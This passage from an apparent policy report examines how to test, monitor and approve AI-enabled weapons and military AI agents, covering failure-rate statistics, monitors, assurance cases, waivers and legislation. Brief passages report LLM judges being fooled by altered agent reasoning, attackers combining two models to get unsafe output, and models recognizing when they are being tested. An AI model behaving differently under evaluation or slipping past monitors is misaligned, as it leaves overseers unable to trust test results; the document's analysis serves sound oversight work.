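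Repairing a system also restarts the count. If a nuclear reactor's protection software fails a test, engineers typically fix it and begin a new series of tests, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Retraining the battery's classifier also restarts the count. If new enemy decoys force the base to retrain it every few months, no version will complete 600,000 passes.

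The rule also assumes that each pass is an independent trial. If the same helicopter flies the same route in clear weather 100 times, the battery will probably treat it the same way each time. If it always did, 600,000 passes in groups of 100 identical ones would count as only 6,000 trials. They could show only that the rate is below 500 per million, which is 100 times the limit.

More testing can't fully remove this doubt. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* analyzes software simple enough to be free of faults. In its cautious calculation, confidence rises with each test passed but levels off below certainty, because a long run of passes could mean that the tests were repeating one another.

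The result applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. To show the same limit separately for ten conditions that an enemy might create, the base would need 6 million clean passes.

### Testing the monitor separately

A separate monitor can greatly reduce the number of trials. Suppose testers want to show that the classifier wrongly selects at most 1 aircraft in 200, and that the monitor misses at most 1 wrongful shot in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives 5 per million. By the rule of three, the classifier needs 600 clean trials and the monitor needs 3,000, for a total of 3,600 instead of the 600,000 needed to test the combined rate directly. Ordinary passes give the monitor nothing to block, so testers must send it false launch commands and count how many it lets through.

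Each test has up to a 5 percent chance of approving a component that is over its limit. By Boole's inequality, testers can then be at least 90 percent confident that both components meet their limits. To guarantee at least 95 percent, they would need 97.5 percent confidence in each component, which takes about 740 clean trials for the first and 3,700 for the second.

The limit on the product of the two rates is better supported than this suggests, because a very good monitor can make up for a classifier that is slightly over its limit. If the components fail independently, a battery with a combined rate above 5 per million would pass both tests at most 1 time in 400. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly warns that combining rule-of-three limits makes the resulting estimate even more pessimistic.

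This calculation assumes that the classifier and the monitor fail independently. Testers could avoid that assumption by trying the monitor only on aircraft that the classifier has mistaken for drones. But if the classifier errs on 1 pass in 200, collecting 3,000 such mistakes takes 600,000 passes, which eliminates the whole reduction in testing.

If the classifier and the monitor don't fail independently, the two tests guarantee much less. The monitor might miss 1 shot in 1,000, and those misses might all fall on passes where the classifier is also wrong, perhaps because both use the same faulty radar. The battery could then wrongly fire on 1 pass in 1,000, which is 200 times the limit.

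Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often AI agents fail together in 18,000 simulated missions where one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same language model, both failed on 90 percent of the missions on which either failed. If each copy failed on 1 percent of missions, then with that overlap both would fail on about 0.95 percent, compared with 0.01 percent if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing one from another company made no significant further difference.

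Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the obvious repair, fitting a statistical model of how failures cluster, can make the problem worse. If the model is wrong, more data narrows the estimate around the wrong value. They instead calculate the lowest reliability consistent with the joint failures they measured. For one chain of four agents, adding more of these measurements raised the guaranteed reliability from about 25 percent to 41 percent. This figure is more trustworthy than one obtained by multiplying the agents' individual reliabilities, but it is far too low for a weapon.

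Car makers face the same problem with redundant sensors. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) finds that redundancy can reduce the testing an automated car needs, but only if engineers verify that the sensors fail independently or include the dependence in their statistics. For the battery, spending money on a separate sensor for the monitor may therefore raise confidence more than running another thousand trials.

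### Simulation, formal verification and conformal prediction

Testers can simulate 600,000 aircraft passes instead of waiting for real ones. They can also simulate situations that would be too dangerous with a real crew, such as a helicopter flying through a drone attack. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises starting with mostly simulated parts and gradually adding real equipment, people and places. Developers can also try flight software on a cheap aircraft, such as a foam model, before moving to a small drone and then a modified fighter.

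The results depend on the simulator resembling the real world in every way that affects the battery. Suppose the battery errs once per million simulated passes, but the simulator leaves out a kind of radar reflection that occurs on 1 real pass in 10,000. If the battery fires wrongly on a tenth of those passes, that adds 10 wrongful firings per million real passes, which is twice the limit. Running more simulated passes would not reveal these errors.

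Testers can check a simulator by recreating real passes and comparing the results. This works best for ordinary conditions, where they need the simulator least, and is harder for rare conditions or tricks an enemy has not used yet. Simulation is therefore more convincing when it finds a failure than when it doesn't, because testers can try to reproduce the failure with real equipment.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. It can cover cases that no tester would think of. For example, engineers might prove that the battery's monitor never permits a launch whose true predicted point of impact is beyond 3 kilometers. If they assume that the radar is never wrong by more than 50 meters, the monitor must block every launch whose measured point is beyond 2,950 meters. The proof then holds even if an enemy chooses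 the target's path.

A proven distance limit on a battery's fire doesn't hold if the enemy can make the radar wrong by 300 meters. A shot that the monitor measures at 2,900 meters could then land at 3,200, beyond the limit, even though the proof is correct. The limit can also fail if the software running on the battery differs from the model that the engineers verified.

Proving anything useful about the classifier is much harder. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small change to an image won't change a neural network's label, but the original label may still be wrong. To prove that the network recognizes every helicopter, they would need a mathematical definition of what a helicopter looks like to the sensors.

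Conformal prediction uses past examples to turn a classifier's scores into decisions with a stated error rate. In a simple version, testers record how strongly each of n known aircraft resembles a drone, according to the classifier. The battery may then fire only at an object that scores higher than all of them. If the next aircraft comes from the same mix as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it scores highest, and that the battery fires at it, is therefore at most:

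1 / (n + 1)

With 999 recorded aircraft, this is 1 in 1,000, and lowering it to 5 per million takes 199,999 aircraft. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over all the samples testers might have collected, and their own sample may have set the threshold too low. To be 95 percent confident in their own threshold, testers need 600,000 aircraft, by the same equation as the rule of three.

Conformal prediction works with any classifier, because a poor one leads to a higher threshold. But the battery then holds fire on more real drones.

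The guarantee fails when the next aircraft doesn't come from the same mix as the recorded ones. A new type of helicopter might look more like a drone than any of those recorded. The change can also be gradual or hard to see. The National Academies cite dirt building up on a sensor and an update to its software, and call detecting such shifts a major challenge. Statisticians can adjust for a shift they can measure, but they can do little about an enemy who flies a drone behind a transport plane to produce a high score.

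All three methods are easier to trust if the developers have not seen the final test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the data used in development. Testers must withhold this set from the developers and include unfamiliar conditions in it, which takes a test office with enough staff and money. They must also be able to detect quickly when data in the field start to differ from the test data.

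The manual suits the battery's classifier, which learned from labeled examples. As issued in December 2024, it does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The department planned to add them once test procedures had matured.

### AI agents in command and control

Militaries are adopting generative AI before those procedures are settled. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

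Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examine whether existing methods can support such a promise. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO organizations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. From the descriptions of the practices, they identified eight assumptions about the system under test and considered how AI agents weaken each one:

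| What ordinary tests assume | Why this is less true of an agent |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible actions into classes and sample each class | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack may look like the same kind of action |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
| The connected tools and systems stay fixed | The agent may gain new tools or work with new agents after the test |
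| Repeated trials come from one stable process | A small early difference can lead to a very different plan |
| Evidence stays current until someone changes the system | The agent's stored memory changes its behavior without a software update |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent may reorder its priorities, and it is hard to tell a response to new intelligence from a misreading of the commander's intent |
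| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents planning supplies, strikes and reconnaissance may each assume different troop positions |
| A person can supervise the system | The agents may do more, and faster, than one person can follow |

According to Richard and colleagues, these changes weaken the argument that connects test results to behavior in the field. A program can complete every required test and still have little reason to trust the agent it deploys.

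They propose ten narrower claims that better methods might support. Three concern what the agent may do:

- People trust the agent only for a stated role and context.
- Testers can recognize an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable.
- Software checks the most consequential actions against explicit rules before the agent carries them out.

Another three concern change over time. Testers should be able to distinguish a real change in behavior from normal variation, find its cause, and correct bad information everywhere it has spread. The last four concern groups of agents. Testers should measure the group as a whole, observe the messages between agents, trace failures to their source, and detect behavior that appears only in the group.

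The first claim requires a bounded mission envelope. Developers of automated cars already do this in a similar way, declaring the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle and then sampling test scenarios from that range. A military might trust an agent to propose fuel deliveries for one brigade, using five named databases, but not to reassign combat units. Testers could then measure how much of that envelope they had covered. The method is harder to apply in war, because an enemy will try to create conditions outside the envelope.

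Even within the envelope, testers need to examine each step an agent takes as well as its final answer, because it might produce a sound delivery plan after consulting a forbidden database or issuing an order it could not take back. Using another AI model as the judge would save labor, but no such judge did well on every type of task in one benchmark that Richard and colleagues cite. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the judges' false-positive rates by as much as 90 percent.

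Executable constraints work like the battery's monitor, without judging the agent's reasoning. For example, a separate program could block any order that moves a unit protecting the main attack unless a commander has approved the move. Engineers can verify the rules before deployment, so the program only has to make a quick comparison at run time. This works for "do not move this unit without approval", but not for "support the commander's intent", which is too vague to prove or check.

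Because agents behave differently from run to run, some rules can only hold with a stated probability. Bhardwaj and colleagues define a contract with hard and soft rules. The agent must have at least the stated probability of breaking no hard rule during a session, and at least the same probability of recovering from any serious lapse in the soft rules within a set number of steps.

Such a contract is a probability limit, so it must also state the period it covers. If the stated probability is 99 percent per session, testers need about 300 clean sessions to support it. An agent that only just meets the contract would still have a 63 percent chance of breaking a hard rule at least once in 100 independent sessions. Where one violation could kill someone, 99 percent is far too low, and a rule that blocks the command is a better choice.

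Testing groups of agents is the least developed part of testing whether a limit holds. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models, although each complied less than 3 percent of the time on its own. They also report that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the claimed effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs. Tests of such groups therefore need many repetitions to distinguish a real difference from that variation.

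The ten claims don't cover the eighth assumption, about human supervision. The authors treat it as a question for research on human performance, and say it can't be settled until testers have measured how stable the agents are. This is a large gap because many military programs rely on a person to catch errors.

Richard and colleagues assess all these methods without running tests of their own. They infer most of the weaknesses from how agents work and how the tests are supposed to work. Secret programs may have solved problems that the public documents leave open. The analysis is a good guide to what a program should have to explain, but it provides no failure rate for any real system. Many of the methods they recommend are new and untried in military command.

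Some language models also often recognize when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 did so 80 percent of the time. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how such models will behave in the field.

### Assembling the evidence

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes building one for each Pentagon AI system around the main claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. Developers break this claim into smaller ones that evidence can support.

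For the hypothetical battery, the main claim might be that in automatic mode at this base, it fires at crewed aircraft on no more than 5 passes per million, and launches no more than four interceptors before a person checks the results. The case could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier selects at most 1 aircraft in 200 | 600 clean trials on data the developers have not seen | Retraining, or aircraft unlike those in the test |
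| The monitor misses at most 1 wrongful shot in 1,000 | 3,000 blocked false launch commands | Commands that are easier to block than real mistakes |
| The two fail independently | Separate sensors, a search for shared faults, and joint tests under jamming | A shared map, clock or power supply |
| The launcher stops after four shots | Tests in which the software keeps ordering it to fire | A restart that resets the counter |
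| The base resembles the test conditions | A comparison of current air traffic with the test data | A new helicopter route or enemy tactic |

The third claim is the weakest because no fixed number of trials can establish it. If testers can't support it, they should replace the product of the two rates with a more cautious figure, even if the battery then misses its limit. The fourth claim is the strongest because its truth doesn't depend on what the classifier does.

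Writing the whole argument in one place helps reviewers notice problems that separate tests miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe a cybersecurity team that looks for ordinary software flaws and a safety board that checks whether a robot's machinery is reliable. The robot could pass both reviews even if a manipulated sensor image could make it move dangerously, because neither group tested for that.

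The Department of Defense warns that assurance cases can be time-consuming and hard to manage, and that overall confidence in them can be difficult to assess. If five statistical claims each have 95 percent confidence, the guaranteed confidence in all five together is only 75 percent. A judgment that two sensors are independent has no percentage attached. Reviewers should therefore ask how the developers calculated an overall figure such as "97 percent confident."

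Other signs of a weak assurance case are easier to spot:

- The main claim says that the system is "safe" or "reliable" but gives no rate, period or conditions.
- The developers report how many tests they ran, but not how closely the tests resemble the intended use.
- They multiply failure rates without showing that the failures are independent.
- The evidence comes from an earlier version of the software, or from a test that continued after a repair without restarting the count.
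- The simulator has never been compared with real results in the conditions that matter most.
- The case relies on a person to catch mistakes, but nobody has measured how many that person catches in the time available.
- It contains no failed tests or unresolved doubts, and does not specify what new evidence would make the developers withdraw the claim.

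## Approving a system, accepting the remaining risk and withdrawing approval

After the tests, someone has to read the assurance case and decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all limits and safeguards are in place.

### Who signs

In the US military, more serious risks need acceptance from more senior officials. MIL-STD-882E prohibits exposing anyone to a known risk from a system until the appropriate authority has accepted it, and Pentagon acquisition rules name that authority. A program manager can accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk goes to the executive who oversees a group of programs, and a high risk goes to the top acquisition official of the military service. For serious and high risks, a representative of the future users must also formally agree.

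For the hypothetical battery, the choice of period would determine who signs, because its risk counts as serious when calculated per day but high when calculated per year. A program manager who wanted a quick approval could report the daily figure, so the department should set the period before anyone calculates the risk.

The users' representative would probably come from the air-defense unit that operates the battery. But the battery might shoot down helicopter and transport crews, so their commander should have to agree too. The signed document should name the software version, the base, the firing mode, the limit and an expiry date.

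### Senior review and waivers

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the procedure in the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research under secretary for the first and the acquisition under secretary for the second.

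The hypothetical battery would probably be exempt from senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against urgent or mass attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. Bases need such defenses quickly, but the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly jets in 2003 were also defensive weapons under human supervision. The officials who accept the remaining risk of an exempt weapon have to be stricter because no senior panel will review it after them.

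The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The annual defense policy law for fiscal year 2026, the National Defense Authorization Act, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must identify the weapon and give the reason and expected duration. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The waiver doesn't need Congress's consent, and the weapon may already be in use when the notice arrives.

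Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. An earlier law requires annual reports on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029, but an old waiver might not appear in them. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring updates on extended and open-ended waivers. Having each waiver lapse on its stated date unless the deputy secretary signs a new one would be safer still.

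### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that are party to the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon rules require a legal review of new weapons. Reviewers ask, for example, whether forces can direct the weapon at a specific military target and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering.

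The hypothetical battery could pass this review and still exceed its limit of 5 wrongful firings per million passes. The law of war mainly protects civilians and people who are no longer fighting, so mistakenly shooting down a friendly military helicopter does not usually violate it. A lawyer would be more concerned about the battery shooting down a civilian medical helicopter or a farmer's drone.

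Each state conducts its own Article 36 reviews, no international body checks them, and governments rarely publish the results. The article doesn't say when a software change turns an approved weapon into a new one. A sensible test is whether the change could alter what the weapon attacks, which is true of retraining the battery's classifier but not of changing the colors on the crew's screen.

### Britain and Australia

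The British Ministry of Defence issued its main rules for military AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. They cover AI throughout the ministry, including software that only gives advice. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

A British program that recommended targets would fall under JSP 936, whereas Maven falls outside the American directive on autonomous weapons. The British approach is better suited to decision-support systems, whose errors can affect thousands of targets. But its risk ratings rely heavily on judgment, and it sets no general limit on how often a system may fail.

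Australia, which is also a party to the protocol, described a "system of control" for autonomous weapons in a 2019 paper for the UN talks. The controls begin with design, testing and legal review, continue through training and targeting, and end with an evaluation after use. That evaluation could show whether the conditions for approval still hold, but the paper gives no data on how well the controls work.

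### What Congress has required

The 2026 act also tells the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the team's framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The framework is due by June 1, 2027, and the assessments of major systems by January 1, 2028. Congress left the performance thresholds to the Pentagon.

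A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department, but the number of users is a poor measure of how much harm a system can do. If each of the 50 hypothetical batteries had nine operators, the classifier would have only 450 users and might not need an assessment that would be mandatory for an office chatbot.

For fiscal year 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much more detailed rules. It approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 in June, as Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reports. According to Arms Control Today, systems would need:

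- ways for people to supervise them and to intervene or stop them
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The committee would also write the Pentagon's existing review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The committee's text largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the text doesn't directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the current waiver process would continue.

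The House version is less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force.

The apparent compromise is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill text dated December 8. It has sections on standards for autonomous systems that shoot down small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. Its section on an alternative path for testing weapons has the same title as one in the committee's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). It is unclear whether the committee's rules on fail-safes, records and incidents were kept in the negotiations.

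Those rules would give more work to the Pentagon's operational test office, which checks whether weapons function in realistic conditions. The committee wants it to ensure that autonomous systems work against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must send Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests, but this protection doesn't fund trials with helicopters and decoys. If the cut goes through, the office will have to test fewer systems, test them less thoroughly or rely more on the developers' own results.

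The Senate committee would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, whose responsibilities would include joint training, doctrine and operational use. The Pentagon is setting up its own Autonomous Warfare Command and aims for it to begin work by October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo reported by DefenseScoop. A single command could collect reports of near misses from every base and notice a shared fault sooner. But it should not approve its own systems, because it will be under pressure to field them.

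### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. When talks failed in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from military contracts.

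Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that act without a person, and that selling them for this purpose would endanger soldiers and civilians. The Pentagon replied that law and policy already govern such uses, and that a private company should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. Unlike a supplier, commanders and elected officials are accountable for the use of force.

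The Pentagon has a better claim than the developer to decide which missions justify a risk. But accepting a risk does not make a model more reliable, and the developer often knows more about how the model fails. They could divide the responsibility by having the developer declare the conditions in which its model works and the failures it knows about. An official who wanted to use the model outside those conditions would have to sign for the additional risk, and the developer could still decline to sell.

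Neither side's contract terms would limit the hypothetical battery well. A ban on fully autonomous weapons might forbid automatic fire even with a small zone, a four-shot cap and no crewed aircraft in the area. Permission for any lawful use would allow automatic fire without those limits. A supplier also has trouble enforcing its terms on a classified network, where it may not see how the military uses its model.

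Anthropic challenged the government in two federal courts. On March 26, 2026, a judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures. On April 8, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither order was a final judgment, and later rulings may have changed these outcomes.

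The government has meanwhile tried to strengthen its position. Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security calls for systems that "respect the chain of command" and orders the Pentagon to prepare to rapidly adopt models from several suppliers. With more suppliers, the Pentagon would depend less on any one company's terms, but it would still need each company to disclose its model's faults. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require notice of unauthorized autonomous action and other risky AI behavior not previously disclosed to the Pentagon.

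### What should suspend or end approval

Officials approve a particular system for particular conditions, so they should reconsider the approval if either changes. Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. The test office would have to certify these weapons before fielding, and they would need retesting after "any significant software update or change in operational environment". The bill does not define "significant", so each program would need its own list of changes that require retesting.

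The rules for near misses need the most care. The bill would require reports when a system selects a target against its commander's intent, even if it never fires. The software at the hypothetical base can classify every passing aircraft while the launcher is disconnected, which reveals two kinds of near miss.

In the first kind, the classifier selects a crewed aircraft and the monitor blocks the shot. A classifier at its limit of 1 error in 200 would make this error about three times in 30 days, so a single case is no reason to suspend the battery. At that rate, seven or more cases would occur in only about 3 percent of 30-day periods. If the error rate had risen to 1 in 50, there would be at least seven in about 95 percent of them.

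In the second kind, the monitor lets the command through and only the disconnected launcher prevents a shot. At a rate of 5 per million passes, this should happen about once in 27 years, so one case is enough to suspend automatic fire.

The base's full list might look like this:

| Trigger | Immediate response | What restores automatic fire |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the classifier, monitor or radar software | The new version may only watch | 600 clean classifier trials and 3,000 clean monitor trials |
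| A move to another base, or a new type of aircraft or flight route | Suspend automatic fire | A comparison with the test data, and trials of whatever is new |
| More than 20 crewed aircraft a day, averaged over a week | Suspend automatic fire | Less traffic, or evidence for a stricter limit per pass |
| Six months since the last full test | Approval expires | A repeat of the tests |
| A new enemy decoy or tactic | Suspend automatic fire | Trials against it |
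| Seven blocked shots at crewed aircraft in 30 days | Suspend automatic fire | A known cause, a repair and new trials |
| One wrongful command that gets past the monitor | Suspend automatic fire and warn the other bases | An investigation and a new signature |
| A fifth shot without renewed permission | Disconnect the launcher | A repair and a repeat of the launcher tests |
| Any shot at a crewed aircraft | End the approval | A full new application |

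The traffic trigger follows from the daily limit. At 5 wrongful firings per million passes, 30 aircraft a day would raise the daily risk to 1.5 in 10,000, even though the battery had not changed. The six-month expiry is a judgment, and a base facing frequent changes in decoys should choose a shorter period.

Any crew member should be able to suspend automatic fire, but only the official who accepted the risk, or someone more senior, should be able to restore it. The monitor should record blocked shots automatically, because a crew that expects to lose its weapon has a reason not to report them. Kelly's bill would also let operators report doubts about a system's reliability without fear of reprisal, and have the Pentagon model its repository on the reporting systems used in aviation safety.

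If the base suspends automatic fire, the crew can still defend it by going back to approving every shot. In the earlier attack by 12 drones, three operators could stop ten this way, more than automatic fire stopped under the four-shot cap. A base that trains three operators can therefore suspend automatic fire with much less danger. After a software update, the base can also keep using the old version, if its approval is still valid, while the new version runs in observation mode for the 30 days needed to collect 600 passes.

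With 50 batteries, one wrongful command should not automatically stop the whole force. If every battery were exactly at its limit and failures were independent, about 1.8 wrongful commands would get past the monitors each year. Two within 30 days would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time, so a second command in that period should suspend automatic fire everywhere. After the first, engineers should look for a shared cause, and if they find one, commanders should suspend every battery immediately.

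### Does review slow fielding too much?

Hegseth argued in his AI strategy memo of January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The September order to speed up counter-drone approvals follows the same reasoning. The usual reply is that commanders won't use a weapon they cannot limit, so skipping the review does not save time.

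The bypassed warnings about old target data in the war against Iran are evidence against that reply. It is more convincing when a failure would kill the commander's own people. An officer whose pilots fly past the battery every day has a strong reason to leave automatic fire off until someone shows that the limit holds. When the likely victims are foreign civilians, that incentive is weaker and outside review matters more.

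Delay also puts lives at risk. In the earlier example with a drone attack every 100 days, automatic fire saves a net 0.004 lives a day, so waiting 30 days means about 0.12 more deaths.

In that example, waiting to test for the suspected fault with helicopters was justified only if the test was likely to find it. If the fault causes a wrongful firing on 1 day in 100, watching ordinary traffic for 30 days has only about a 26 percent chance of revealing it, so testers should deliberately fly helicopters past the battery. Spending those 30 days waiting for a signature would lead to the same expected loss of 0.12 lives at the base, without any test for the fault.

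The Pentagon can save time without dropping that test. A new base could reuse the counter-drone task force's shared findings on the launcher and interceptor and spend its time testing the battery against its own air traffic.
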